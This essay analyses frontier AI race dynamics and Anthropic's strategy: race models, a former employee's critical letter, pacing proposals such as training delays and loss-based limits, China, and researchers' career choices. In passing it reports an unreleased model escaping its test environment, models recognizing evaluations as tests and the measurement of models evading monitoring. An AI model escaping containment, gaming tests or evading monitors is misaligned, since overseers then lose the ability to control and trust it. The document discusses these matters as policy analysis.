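Unlike the models so far, the one in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is about how quickly companies develop AI. It covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months. A common limit on the share of computing power they spend on making AI more capable would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project,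 and the other two numbers depend on them, so these are not forecasts.

The difference arises because a company that speeds up gets the full increase in its own chance of winning but bears only part of the danger it adds. With more companies, each bears a smaller part and has more reason to race. This result assumes that new companies leave the industry's total danger unchanged at a given level of research. If each new company adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

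Companies can also respond to one another over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can race, slow down or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable and they can hold each other to a safe pace. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are stable, so which one occurs can depend on what each firm expects its rival to do. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a firm can build up a hidden lead before its rival can react. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can't use what they learn about one another to keep an agreement.

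*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether companies wait. Everyone suffers the catastrophe equally, whoever causes it, so it cancels out when a company compares deploying now with waiting. This reasoning appeals to people who think someone else will build dangerous AI anyway. It is much weaker if a company's own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

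### What the models leave out

Anthropic's question is whether it should be in the race at all, but most of these models take the competitors as given. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a version in which countries choose how much to spend, where staying out may be the best choice.

The 2013 model also assumes that every team fears disaster equally, so it can't represent an unusually careful competitor. Adding Anthropic to it would be the same as adding another OpenAI. Emery-Xu and colleagues let countries differ in how much they mind a disaster, which is closer to the situation here. In their model, the race becomes safer, on average, as its participants care more about avoiding disaster. But a careful country takes fewer precautions against a careless rival than it would against another careful one. Replacing a careless competitor with a careful one should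 therefore help, though by less than the careful one's intentions suggest. Anthropic, however, joined the existing companies rather than replacing one of them, and the models are much less informative about whether adding a careful competitor helps or hurts.

The 2013 model also omits the possibility of a race to the top, so it includes most of the downsides of entering a race but few of the possible benefits.

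### How each careful company led to another

The history of frontier companies looks uncomfortably like a model in which *n* keeps rising. In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, then the best-known company trying to build general AI. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December.

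In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building general AI before OpenAI did. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended something similar, since they thought encouraging groups to merge was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. Instead, a group of OpenAI's researchers left after a dispute with its leaders and started another company, Anthropic, in 2021.

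Amodei writes that he had wondered years earlier whether to work on AI at all. Part of his answer was that the chance of disaster depends on choices developers make, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If so, it makes sense to want careful developers, but this doesn't settle whether they should start a new company or improve an existing one.

Musk founded xAI in 2023, after saying that he would pause advanced AI if he could but that a pause seemed unrealistic. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence the following year. Each founder could truthfully say that a race was already under way, and each new company strengthened that claim for the next founder. But not every new company added a full competitor's worth of speed to the race. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI or joined Google, for example, they would presumably have made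 those companies faster.

### Would rivals have got there anyway?

Much of the case against Anthropic's founders is about their work at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and several other future founders published the "scaling laws", which describe how language models improve with more data, more computing power and more parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). GPT-3 followed in May with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

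According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer, though some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. He argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible to increase its lead but not release the resulting model immediately. This is an early version of the endgame argument. Others soon learned of OpenAI's lead, however, and Hao reports that GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models and stirred interest at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies.

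Amodei's team expected another company to do the same thing soon if OpenAI didn't. Google certainly could have, since its researchers had invented the transformer, the design on which GPT-3 is based, and it had far more money. But Hao reports that Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, proposed pooling computing power for one giant model, and that Google's leaders adopted the proposal only after ChatGPT frightened them, more than two years after GPT-3. People who claim that rivals would have been only months behind often assume that a company able to build such a model would also have decided to pay for it.

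One way to estimate the difference is to see how long rivals took to release something comparable.

| First release | Comparable release by a rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | PanGu-α (Huawei, April 2021) | 11 months |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Gemini Ultra (Google, February 2024) | 11 months |
| Claude's computer use (Anthropic, October 2024) | Operator (OpenAI, January 2025) | 3 months |
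| Claude Code (Anthropic, February 2025) | Codex CLI (OpenAI, April 2025) | 2 months |

The bottom two rows fit the defense that Anthropic's rivals were only months behind. OpenAI released an agent that operates a computer just three months after Anthropic did, so it had probably started work before seeing Anthropic's. But these gaps can understate or overstate how much the first company sped up its rivals. They understate it if the first release showed rivals what was possible or made them hurry, because the rivals would have taken longer without it. They overstate it if the first company's staff and chips would otherwise have gone to those rivals, who would have moved faster with them. And a product that arrives three months early brings dangerous AI forward by three months only if the lack of that product was holding up everything else.

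Even a few months of acceleration may cancel the entire benefit of staying at the frontier. At the invented rates used earlier, three months near the end would be enough. If GPT-3 brought the whole sequence forward by a year, it did less damage in this example than a full year might suggest, because the world mainly lost a year with weak models. Governments also lost a year of preparation, which the example doesn't count.

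Anthropic can't undo GPT-3 now, so GPT-3 doesn't settle whether the company should keep competing. It is relevant to how far people should trust the founders' judgment about leads, since they expected to hold one and ended up helping to start a race. Better evidence of Anthropic's own effect would be what OpenAI and Google planned before and after Anthropic's major releases. Hao's reporting provides some of this evidence for the ChatGPT period. Very little is public for 2025 and 2026, when Anthropic was often ahead, so neither side can reliably estimate how much the company sped up the race.

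### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh spent nearly two years at Anthropic, where he trained models to use computers and later led an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026; published November 26, updated December 1), he writes that he left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off" with Anthropic in it. Hundreds of conversations since then with employees of other companies, people in AI safety and journalists have strengthened his doubts.

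Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He argues that if good people believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. That makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay at the frontier. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

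He sees this in how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it saw pushing toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also gives two examples of safety policies that gave way to competition: the promise to pause unilaterally and a decision, later reversed, to end zero data retention, under which the company doesn't keep a customer's data.

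Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has "significantly accelerated the AI race" by pushing the frontier forward itself, by speeding up China through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. He is more worried, though, that "dogmatic and hawkish views" of competitors and China have held back cooperation.

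He thinks the two problems are connected. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, especially of Altman and OpenAI, because a more charitable view would make its own acceleration harder to defend. Individuals are in the same position. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to consider that work he was proud of might have made the world worse, and he recognized how much of his reasoning was motivated only after he had left.

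Zarkesh's main example is OpenAI's decision on November 22 to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Companies guard these figures closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" and a step toward a shared way of pacing AI. Someone who already distrusts OpenAI could as easily see it as a bid for advantage. He admits that a limit based on perplexity might well suit OpenAI, and that perplexity is only a very rough guide to how much harm a model can do. But he says any mechanism will face reasonable objections, and he fears that Anthropic will struggle to tell its honest objections from its competitive ones.

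In his letter, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with valuable alignment research, its work on regulation and, more recently, embedded evaluators, a delay to its next large training run and the transfer of many capabilities researchers to safety. He doesn't call for the company to shut down, and he no longer thinks the case for its existence has to depend on a low opinion of its competitors. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he argues that setting an example has less effect on companies that don't trust the one setting it. He also wants Amodei and Altman to talk directly, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*. That headline makes Anthropic's view sound more extreme than Zarkesh does. He describes it as a belief that the company is *more likely* than others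 to do good.

Zarkesh worked at Anthropic much longer than Coxon did, so he is a better witness to how its thinking changed. Outsiders can also check some of the policy changes he lists. It is harder to check whether Anthropic's attitude prevented any cooperation, because agreements that never happened leave little evidence. Having a motive to distrust OpenAI doesn't make the distrust mistaken, and OpenAI did promise evaluators employee-like access and then give them much less. People who leave a company have motives too, because it is more comfortable to believe they were right to leave.

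The race models support his concern about hostility more than his claim of significant acceleration. In the 2013 model, lower hostility never makes things worse. Where racing and pacing are both stable outcomes, companies that expect the worst of each other can end up racing when they didn't have to. But a company can't tell from goodwill alone whether its rival is secretly building a lead, so Anthropic would still have good reason to insist on verification.

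Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to a Business Insider report that Faisal cites. Amodei gives the company's general position in his November essay, where he concedes "many mistakes" but thinks the record validates the strategy. He still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also wants to coordinate with China on safety, and he praises a new hotline for reporting incidents between the US and Chinese governments.

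Anthropic could answer part of the letter by publishing its own perplexity figures, as OpenAI has done. If both companies kept publishing them, outsiders could start to check whether one speeds up after the other pulls ahead.

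## What would happen if a leading company slowed down or stopped?

Anthropic has since published those figures. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, released the company's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in return for OpenAI's. Slowing down together is one of four choices open to frontier companies, and Kaplan was responding to a proposal for how companies might do it.

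| Choice | What its supporters expect | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | The benefits of AI come sooner, and a careful company keeps its influence | Whether safety work can keep up |
| Lead, then spend the lead | The company pauses at the most dangerous point and works on alignment | How long its lead is by then |
| Slow down now, alone or with others | Safety work gets more time, and rivals or lawmakers follow | Whether anyone does follow |
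| Shut down, or do only safety research | The shock makes governments act | Whether the warning does more good than the company would have done |

Few heads of frontier companies still defend developing AI at full speed, at least in public. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all agreed with Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared. Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier, but he runs Nvidia, a chipmaker, rather than a frontier AI company.

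There is still a case for speed. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI leads to cures sooner, then slowing it down means some people will die who would otherwise have been saved, even if the delay also makes a catastrophe less likely.

But full speed is now much faster than it used to be. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss, which is lower for models that predict text better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so outsiders can't check the figures. If they are right, safety research that kept up with the models of 2025 could easily fall behind those of 2027.

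Accidents have also interrupted the race. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. A company that plans to continue at full speed may therefore end up pausing anyway, but after something has gone wrong.

### Leading now and pausing later

In a critique of Anthropic's strategy, CA23 infers from the company's behavior that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. Anthropic would then complete the intelligence explosion and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive use of AI such as stopping anyone else from building a dangerous system. Anthropic has not announced such a plan, and the plan doesn't fit Amodei's account of the race to the top.

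CA23 describes the plan as deeply flawed, but also as one of very few complete plans for reaching lasting safety, and possibly the best one if the risk of misalignment were negligible. It adds that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy.

A late pause could be very valuable if it were long enough. In a comment on *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, one reader guessed that the risk would be around 40% with a token effort and 20% with a well-run one-year pause. The commenter considered devoting half of the company's computing power and researchers to safety for two years, around the time AI research became fully automated, roughly equivalent to such a pause. The commenter had very low confidence in these numbers and wasn't sure Anthropic was aiming for a one-year pause.

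CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month. If the 20-point benefit were spread evenly over the year, a month would be worth about 1.7 points. It could be worth less, because a company needs time to move people to new work and some research steps have to be done in order, or more, because the AI systems available by then might do a lot of research in a month. Either way, the benefit would have to outweigh the risk Anthropic added by racing for the lead.

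The company would also have to recognize the right moment to stop. It could pause too early and use up its lead studying models that don't yet show the most serious problems, or pause so late that it may already have lost control. To decide, it would rely on tests that models increasingly recognize as tests. When the month is over, a rival will have caught up whether or not the research has succeeded. If it hasn't, Anthropic would have to choose between continuing with a system it couldn't align and letting someone else take the lead. This is the weakest point of the plan, because the purpose of getting a lead was to avoid that choice.

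A thief could also end the lead at any time by copying the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that intends to pause later therefore needs excellent security first.

### What Anthropic's six-week delay bought

Anthropic tried a small version of slowing down alone in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explained that the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of the weights first. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

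The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated the effect using its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in this model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The six-week delay sets Anthropic back by only a few days because the company did not stop its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models, with the best existing models as assistants. A training run that starts in January can use what they learn in the meantime, so it should produce a better model than one started in November. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If, as a made-up example, the new model would have made research 6% faster than the old one, going without it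 for 42 days would set the company back about two and a half days.

Anthropic also announced a waiting period, which is shorter but has a larger effect in the model. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. The wait applies to every such model, so its effects add up, and each wait slows the company more as models become better at research. Amodei called it an experiment and said it could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days at first.

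In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the effects of similar waits. Their results are broadly consistent with Lifland's.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
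| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. They are also medians of wide ranges. Gould and Bostock explain that even long waits have modest effects because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They point out that Amodei wanted "an extra year or two" for alignment, which his proposals would not provide; a delay of 126 days is about a third of a year.

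*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is harsher. Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability, which he considers optimistic. Waiting 14 days for each generation adds up to 84 days, and the modeled delay to superintelligence is less than half of that.

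These calculations cover only timing, not what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If the next model is harder to steal and better aligned, the delay could reduce risk without postponing anything. The calculations also don't capture everything else Anthropic changed. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards. That could slow Anthropic's research more than postponing the training run does.

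The two-to-three-day figure also leaves out how rivals and lawmakers respond. Rivals could use the six weeks to win Anthropic's customers, or they could follow its example. If OpenAI were going to reach dangerous capabilities first, a delay at Anthropic would not postpone them unless OpenAI slowed down too. Lawmakers may take a request for regulation more seriously from a company that has already accepted some of the burden. Presumably for this reason, Amodei announced the delay in the same essay as his proposals for a federal law, but the essay is too recent to judge its effect on Congress.

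OpenAI's leaders responded within hours. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting, describes a post in which Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as confidence in safety methods grew. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable model in September, putting itself at a real competitive disadvantage. But their proposal was less detailed than Amodei's and gave government no role, and OpenAI had been discussing pacing for months. Their response is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's delay changed anything at OpenAI.

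Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's share price can't show how investors would react to a year's delay, but it makes it harder to argue that they would never tolerate restraint.

Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's "two to three days" can both be right, because Anthropic may have to sell an older model for six extra weeks while its rivals release new ones, even though its research hardly slows. Postponing one training run is therefore a poor way to gain time, since the company competes at a disadvantage for weeks to give the world a few extra days. The stronger reason for the delay is the security and alignment work that Anthropic wanted to finish first.

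### Slowing down together

A company that slows down loses much less ground to its rivals if they slow down too. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which Samuel Marks signed in July 2026, came from more than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes it.

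The letter's signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People could sign this whether or not they wanted an immediate slowdown, so the letter shows that many insiders were worried, but not how many would have accepted a pause.

Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps. First, companies would host embedded evaluators, who could check whether they kept any promise to slow down. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Antitrust law is one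 obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

Companies also need to agree on what to limit. By October, Altman was briefing OpenAI's employees on three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted a "reality check" on how hard it would be to get every developer to agree.

On November 22, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested using pretraining loss. A company measures this by giving a model text it hasn't seen and recording the probability the model assigns to each correct next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a 50% probability would have a loss of 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68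 to 0.7 on OpenAI's data, but doesn't know what they will be.

He proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss "and other measurements", and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI to a standard they had defined in advance. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. This is more specific than a promise to be careful, because everyone would know what had to happen before development could continue.

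Companies can't compare their losses directly, however. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If predicting a word adds 1.2 to the total loss, the average loss per token is 1.2 for a model that treats the word as one token, but 0.6 for a model that splits it into two. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to a limit than equally good models from OpenAI. Companies could fix this by using the same test text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that an outside organization could create such a test fairly easily.

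The problems Kaplan raises are harder to fix. Loss does not reflect what models learn through reinforcement learning, such as how to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

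Companies could also evade the limit by raising a model's measured loss without making the model less capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that gave zero probability to every token containing the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, and it may not always be clear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

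Kaplan's most worrying objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. So the limit could make models more dangerous at the same level of ability. He would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

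Shaya Zarkesh had feared that Anthropic would struggle to separate its honest objections from its competitive ones. Anthropic's objections here look mostly honest, since the AI Futures Project, which has no models to sell, raised similar problems, and Pachocki had acknowledged that loss doesn't measure progress outside pretraining. Pachocki had always wanted other measurements too, so he and Kaplan don't disagree much.

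Larsen and colleagues support even a simple limit on loss, although they worry about what would happen when it ended. Researchers could keep inventing better training methods while the limit was in force, and those methods could produce a sudden jump in ability once it was lifted or one company broke it. The methods could also leak and speed up other developers. The delay would still be useful if the extra time for safety work outweighed the danger of faster progress later. The group would prefer to limit improvements in training methods too, and wants an outside organization to judge compliance, which Pachocki did not mention.

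### Would China carry on?

Even if every American company slowed down, others might not. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei argued that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, because AI was too valuable to them economically and militarily and nobody could enforce an agreement. He saw room for a slight slowdown if democracies denied those countries advanced chips and used the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. By November he wanted a bigger slowdown, but he still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

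This is an argument about democracies as a group, so it has little bearing on whether Anthropic should slow down alone. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic stopped, its American rivals would probably still be ahead of China. The risk of China taking the lead becomes serious only if all the leading American companies stop for a long time.

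His estimate also suggests how long companies could pause without losing their lead. Anthropic may have less than a month before an American rival catches up if it pauses alone. If American companies paused together, they might have 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up. They could therefore pause together for three or four months and stay in first place, which is longer than any one company could manage alone.

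They might lose even less ground than this suggests. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. As a made-up example, if a third of China's progress depended on American advances, a six-month American pause would shorten the lead by about four months.

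Amodei and his critics at the AI Futures Project disagree more about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks China would probably have to take part. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume research, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project's longer plan would delay superintelligence until 2040.

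The group's plan would test whether China is willing to slow down, whereas Amodei's January essay came close to assuming the answer. A short pause before an agreement would use up some of the lead but leave most of it intact, and if China refused to slow down, that would be useful to know. Neither government took up Amodei's September proposal in the days after he published it, according to Parekh, so nobody yet knows what China would accept.

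Chip controls could lengthen the lead in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei supports three chip-control bills, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. Both men think the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But the controls could make China less willing to cooperate, and Amodei's plan relies on both the controls and China's cooperation.

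An agreement would also need verification. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data center's electricity use, so a limit on very large training runs is the easiest kind to check. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would help a little by requiring exported chips to have a way to verify their location. Better training methods are much harder to detect because a few researchers can develop them on far fewer chips. To check a limit on pretraining loss, auditors might have to read a company's code and training data. American companies have only just begun to let outsiders see material like that, and China would have to show it to a rival power. So far, the two governments have only their incident hotline, through which each learns what the other chooses to report.

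The difficulty of verification is therefore a good reason to doubt that a long international pause could happen soon. It is a weaker objection to a short American pause, which wouldn't depend on China keeping a promise.

### Shutting down

A frontier company could also shut down and announce that its technology might kill everyone and that nobody knows how to make it safe. Supporters of this idea think it would answer the claim that someone else will build dangerous AI anyway. Governments would find the warning hard to dismiss as marketing, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be giving up nearly all of its value. Rivals that say they would slow down if others did would also have less of an excuse to keep going.

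Suggestions to stop now come from inside the leading companies as well as outside. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, summarizes an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt their most capable internal models can be released safely. The debate is partly about whether to keep future models for internal use and partly about whether to train new ones at all. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from people who would misuse it but, unlike not training it, still lets the company use it to build the next one.

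The main objection to shutting down as a warning is that it might not work, and the company could do it only once. Many people would assume that the business had failed or that the AI bubble was bursting. Customers would move to rivals, which would also hire many of the staff. If a careful company closed and its best capabilities researchers joined OpenAI, OpenAI might move faster, with no careful company in the lead to set a better example. Anthropic's investors could sue, although its directors may weigh its public purpose against shareholders' returns because it is a public benefit corporation.

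The company could avoid some of this by turning wholly to safety research. It would stop training more capable models and spend its money studying the ones it already had, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". That would give it an advantage over alignment researchers before 2020, who, as skeptics point out, made little progress when they had no powerful models to study. The company's models would become less useful as rivals moved on to systems with different problems, and it would then need access to those systems. It could keep selling its old models to pay for the work, but at falling prices as better ones appeared.

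Whether a shutdown would be worthwhile depends heavily on how likely the warning is to work. In the earlier invented example, the risk of catastrophe was 20% without the careful company and 17% with it, before counting acceleration. Suppose a shutdown might frighten governments into adopting rules that cut the risk from 20% to 10%. If the company had not been accelerating AI, closing would reduce the risk only if the chance of getting those rules were above 30%. If the company's acceleration had been adding 2 percentage points of risk, the chance would only need to be above 10%.

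## Does it matter whether one researcher stays or leaves?

One employee can't pause a frontier company, so whether someone should work at Anthropic does not follow directly from whether Anthropic should compete. When Carlsmith moved there, he wrote that, as a first approximation, people should expect their work to strengthen whatever their employer is already doing, so working for a harmful institution is usually harmful. But a particular job can have the opposite effect. He knew people working on AI safety at institutions he thought more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he believed they were right to be there. He also thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, with less confidence than he would have liked. But this judgment did not settle for him whether he should work there.

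### Who would do the job instead?

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone else, who might save nine. By taking the job, Sophie therefore saves only one additional life a week.

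The same reasoning makes harmful jobs look less harmful. If Sophie became an engineer at a petrochemical company, she would probably cause no more emissions than whoever would have taken the job instead, and she might cause fewer because she cares about the climate. (Whether this would excuse her part in the harm is a separate moral question.) A researcher who makes AI models more capable can make a similar argument, since thousands of people want the job.

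MacAskill helped found 80,000 Hours, the career-advice nonprofit that popularized this argument and later apologized for oversimplifying it. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains that employers who lose their first choice may leave the job empty. The first choice may also be much better than the second. Even if half of a large harm would happen anyway, the remaining half is still large.

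The person who doesn't get the job does other work instead. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) argues that comparing someone with their immediate replacement is misleading because each replacement leaves another job to fill. Suppose the best candidate for a safety job would do 10 units of useful work a year and the second-best would do 9. If the best candidate takes the job, the second-best goes to a government institute and does 6 units a year there, where a third person would otherwise have done 5. Comparing the two candidates in the safety job alone credits the best candidate with 1 unit a year, but including the extra unit at the institute raises this to 2.

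Frontier companies seem to have trouble finding enough good people, despite having many applicants. 80,000 Hours infers this from the companies' high salaries and fast hiring. An extra researcher therefore probably adds to the total work done, which weakens the excuse that someone else would have done the same work.

Suppose that 200 researchers contribute equally to a company's progress in pretraining, and one of them quits. If the company takes 90 days to fill the job, progress is half a percent slower during that time, for a total delay of about eleven hours. At the invented rate used earlier, where losing a month near the end adds 1 percentage point of risk, that delay adds about 0.015 points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, this amounts to about 1.2 million expected deaths. The choice to stay or leave can therefore matter more than anything else a researcher ever does, even if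 they are highly replaceable.

The delay matters much less if another company is going to reach dangerous AI first, and it may disappear if the researcher joins a rival. Someone who leaves pretraining because it is dangerous should therefore care a lot about where they go next.

### Three jobs at the same company

A pretraining researcher mostly adds to capabilities. 80,000 Hours says that scaling up models is the work likely to accelerate AI most, and expects work done after pretraining to accelerate it less. But it last substantially updated that advice in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1 showed how much training after pretraining could add to capabilities. Someone who trains models to solve problems or use computers can no longer assume that this is the safer kind of capabilities work.

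Pretraining researchers contribute little to safety directly, though one who worries about it may notice a problem early or argue for stopping a training run. A replacement might be just as productive and less likely to object. Pretraining researchers affect the company's reputation mainly among other researchers, who want to work with talented people. The public seldom hears of a researcher unless they resign.

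A safety researcher's contribution is harder to replace, because fewer people have the skills. The work can still add to capabilities, as training on human preferences did, but 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance. Safety work also lends the company credibility that it may not deserve. Carlsmith published his doubts partly so that people would not read his move to Anthropic as a general endorsement of the company.

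How much a safety researcher adds also depends on how many colleagues are already doing the same work. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a careless company with ten employees who worry about losing control of AI. They have little money or influence, so they can only do things that use little computing power and don't inconvenience anyone much. They could still collect evidence of danger, add some safeguards and do alignment research. The first few people at such a company might find easy improvements that nobody else has bothered to make, whereas Anthropic already employs many safety researchers.

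This suggests that some of Anthropic's safety researchers would do more good at a worse company, if they could tolerate working there. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, doubts that many could. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that people who disagree with their company's mission tend to quit within a couple of years. He thought most people should choose an employer they agree with, but he also found it scary to imagine a leading company with nobody worried about safety.

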